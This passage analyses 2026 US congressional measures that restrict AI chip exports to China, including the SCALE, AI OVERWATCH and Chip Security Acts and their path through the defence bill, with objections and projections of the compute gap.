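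The SCALE Act alone would not have prevented this kind of problem. It would require a licence to rent chips to Chinese companies, as investigators suspected Megaspeed of doing, but it would give BIS no new inspectors and no way to track chips after export. The Chip Security Act seems better suited to the problem.

### The defence bill

Congress has passed a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) every year for more than half a century, which makes it a good way to pass bills that might not pass alone. In July 2026, Senate leaders put the AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH Acts into the manager's amendment, a package of agreed changes to the Senate's version of the NDAA. They shortened the ban on Blackwell sales from two years to 18 months, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report reprinted by Senator Jim Banks' office.

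Banks, who leads the Senate effort for the AI OVERWATCH Act, presented it as a way to write Trump's own restrictions into law. According to *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), before licensing less advanced AI chips, Commerce would have to certify to Congress that the exports would not undermine American supply, divert factory capacity or allow unauthorised remote access. The January rule and the SCALE Act call for similar promises from exporters. Under Banks's version, officials would have to vouch for the sale themselves, and Congress could question them if they were wrong.

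By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defence bill (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills 2026). That approach had worked a year earlier, when negotiators dropped Banks's GAIN AI Act.

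This time the scandal made it harder. Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled support for the chip bills on 3 December, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). At the hearing that day he said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

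Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, which draws partly on Bloomberg's reporting. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures and expected to release the text within days. By this account, the package would:

- ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months;
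- give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips;
- restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in data centres abroad;
- require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad; and
- restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment.

These terms could still change before the final text appears.

President Trump's position is unclear. In January David Sacks, then his AI adviser, endorsed a post's claim that the AI OVERWATCH Act would handicap Trump's dealings with China. In July the administration had still not publicly stated its views on any of the three bills. Trump supported Huang during the scandal and called him twice while Huang was out of the job. But Trump's own policy already keeps Blackwells out of China, and Mast says the administration gave technical help with his bill.

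Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) suggests that Trump may have to bargain. If Congress passed the chip measures, he could stop them only by vetoing the whole defence bill. He vetoed an earlier defence bill in December 2020 over other provisions, and Congress overrode him.

### Objections and replies

Sacks objected that a president needs freedom to use chip exports in negotiations with China. Mast replied that the bill would reinforce Trump's existing restrictions on the best chips. They disagree about how much freedom a president should have. Sacks would call the administration's 2025 reversal on the H20 useful flexibility, while the bill's supporters can cite it as the reason to put a limit into law.

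Darrell Issa, a California Republican, told the committee that "Congress is not a good regulator" and worried that a review at the end of the licensing process would delay production. He suggested moving it to the beginning. The 30-day window limits the delay, but a company could still learn very late that Congress objected to a sale. The SCALE Act handles this better because companies would know in advance from its yearly limit which chips they could not sell, though not which of the remaining applications BIS would approve.

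Makers of chipmaking equipment won a concession when negotiators replaced a ban on servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement for American permission. A ban could have been expensive for ASML, which expects about 20 percent of its revenue this year to come from China. The concession weakens the bill because the machines need regular maintenance, and permitted servicing could let China keep more of them running.

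On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can track its processors for government audits. That makes it harder to argue that tracking is impractical, although a company that controls its own tracking system may still object to one designed by the Commerce Department.

Beijing objected in July that the measures would cause "arbitrary disruption and damage" to global supply chains. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, said these chains reflect the law of the market and the choices of businesses (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Export controls do override businesses' choices, but so does Beijing, which requires state-funded data centres to use Chinese AI chips and has held back H200s that Chinese companies wanted to buy.

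Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that supports all three bills, argues that they would counter legal and illegal efforts to acquire the technology China needs to overtake the United States (Rocco, *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*). Huang and others continue to object that controls speed up China's efforts to become self-reliant, which the group's argument does not answer.

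Rhodium Group links the disagreement to whether AI will soon be able to build its own successors without human help. Anthropic and many supporters of controls think such AI could give the leading country a decisive advantage, so a lead of even a few years in computing power would be very valuable. Huang treats this ability as another step in ordinary AI development. On that view, the long-term harm from losing the Chinese market matters more.

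### Which of the SCALE Act's tasks the other measures perform

| Task in the SCALE Act | Closest measure by December 2026 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Publish metrics for China's AI hardware | none | – |
| Refuse chips above a limit | AI OVERWATCH Act | no link to Chinese production |
| Reset the limit every year | none | – |
| Cap adversaries' total AI hardware | none | – |
| Control rented chips | November rule and defence bill | the rule sets a threshold for each data centre |
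| Cover Chinese companies abroad | May guidance and November rule | narrower test of who counts as Chinese |
| Protect American supply | January rule and AI OVERWATCH Act | Commerce would certify as well as the exporter |

Two House bills would require reports containing some of the information Moolenaar wants. In January the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 47 to 0 for a bill from James Moylan, Guam's delegate, that would require an annual report on China's AI capabilities. In April it voted 43 to 0 for a bill from Greg Stanton, an Arizona Democrat, that would require the State Department to report on how well American chip controls are working. These votes suggest members of both parties want better evidence. But Moylan said his report would assess the whole Chinese AI ecosystem, a much broader task than counting chips. Neither bill would use its findings to set an export limit.

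The AI OVERWATCH Act would be looser than the SCALE Act on the H200, because BIS could continue to license it. The two bills would have the same result for Blackwell chips, based on 2026 data. But the label "Blackwell-class" is imprecise. Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 uses the Blackwell design but has half the H200's processing power, so whether China could buy it would depend on the thresholds in the final text.

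If the ban became law at the end of December 2026, it would last 18 months, until mid-2028, regardless of what chips China could make by then. Fixed limits could become outdated well before then. BIS's January rule offers case-by-case review only to chips with memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Huawei's Ascend 960DT, with a bandwidth of 9,600 gigabytes per second, is due in the first quarter of 2027 under the newer schedule that Reuters reported in 2026. If Huawei made it in volume, the rule would hold American companies below a Chinese rival's memory bandwidth until officials rewrote it, and Congress might also have to act if it had put the same number into law. The SCALE Act would require a new assessment every year, but the limit would rise only if Huawei's chip passed the production test.

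None of the measures would cap China's total. The November rule comes closest, but its threshold applies to each data centre or group of linked data centres. A hundred unconnected data centres could each provide Chinese companies with 12 million TPP without needing a licence under that provision. Together they would provide the processing power of about 76,000 H200s.

Rhodium Group has estimated how far different policies would widen the gap between computing power installed in the United States and all the computing power available to Chinese companies, which is close to what the SCALE Act would measure. In its looser scenario, Trump lets Chinese companies rent from large American cloud companies. In the stricter one, the United States enforces its controls on smuggling and renting and also withdraws the H200 licences.

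| Policy and Chinese chip production | US lead in 2027 | US lead in 2030 | China as a share of the US total in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser, production grows strongly | 7 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 33% |
| Looser, production grows weakly | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 20% |
| Stricter, production grows strongly | 12 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 20% |
| Stricter, production grows weakly | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 6% |

The SCALE Act's 5 percent line requires a US lead of 20 to 1, which the United States does not reach in any row. If the Institute for Progress' ratio continued, China would be below the line in about two years. Rhodium Group's figures are less favourable to the United States, and they also suggest that Chinese production will matter as much as American policy by 2030. If Chinese output grows strongly, even the stricter policy leaves the United States with a smaller lead than in 2027.
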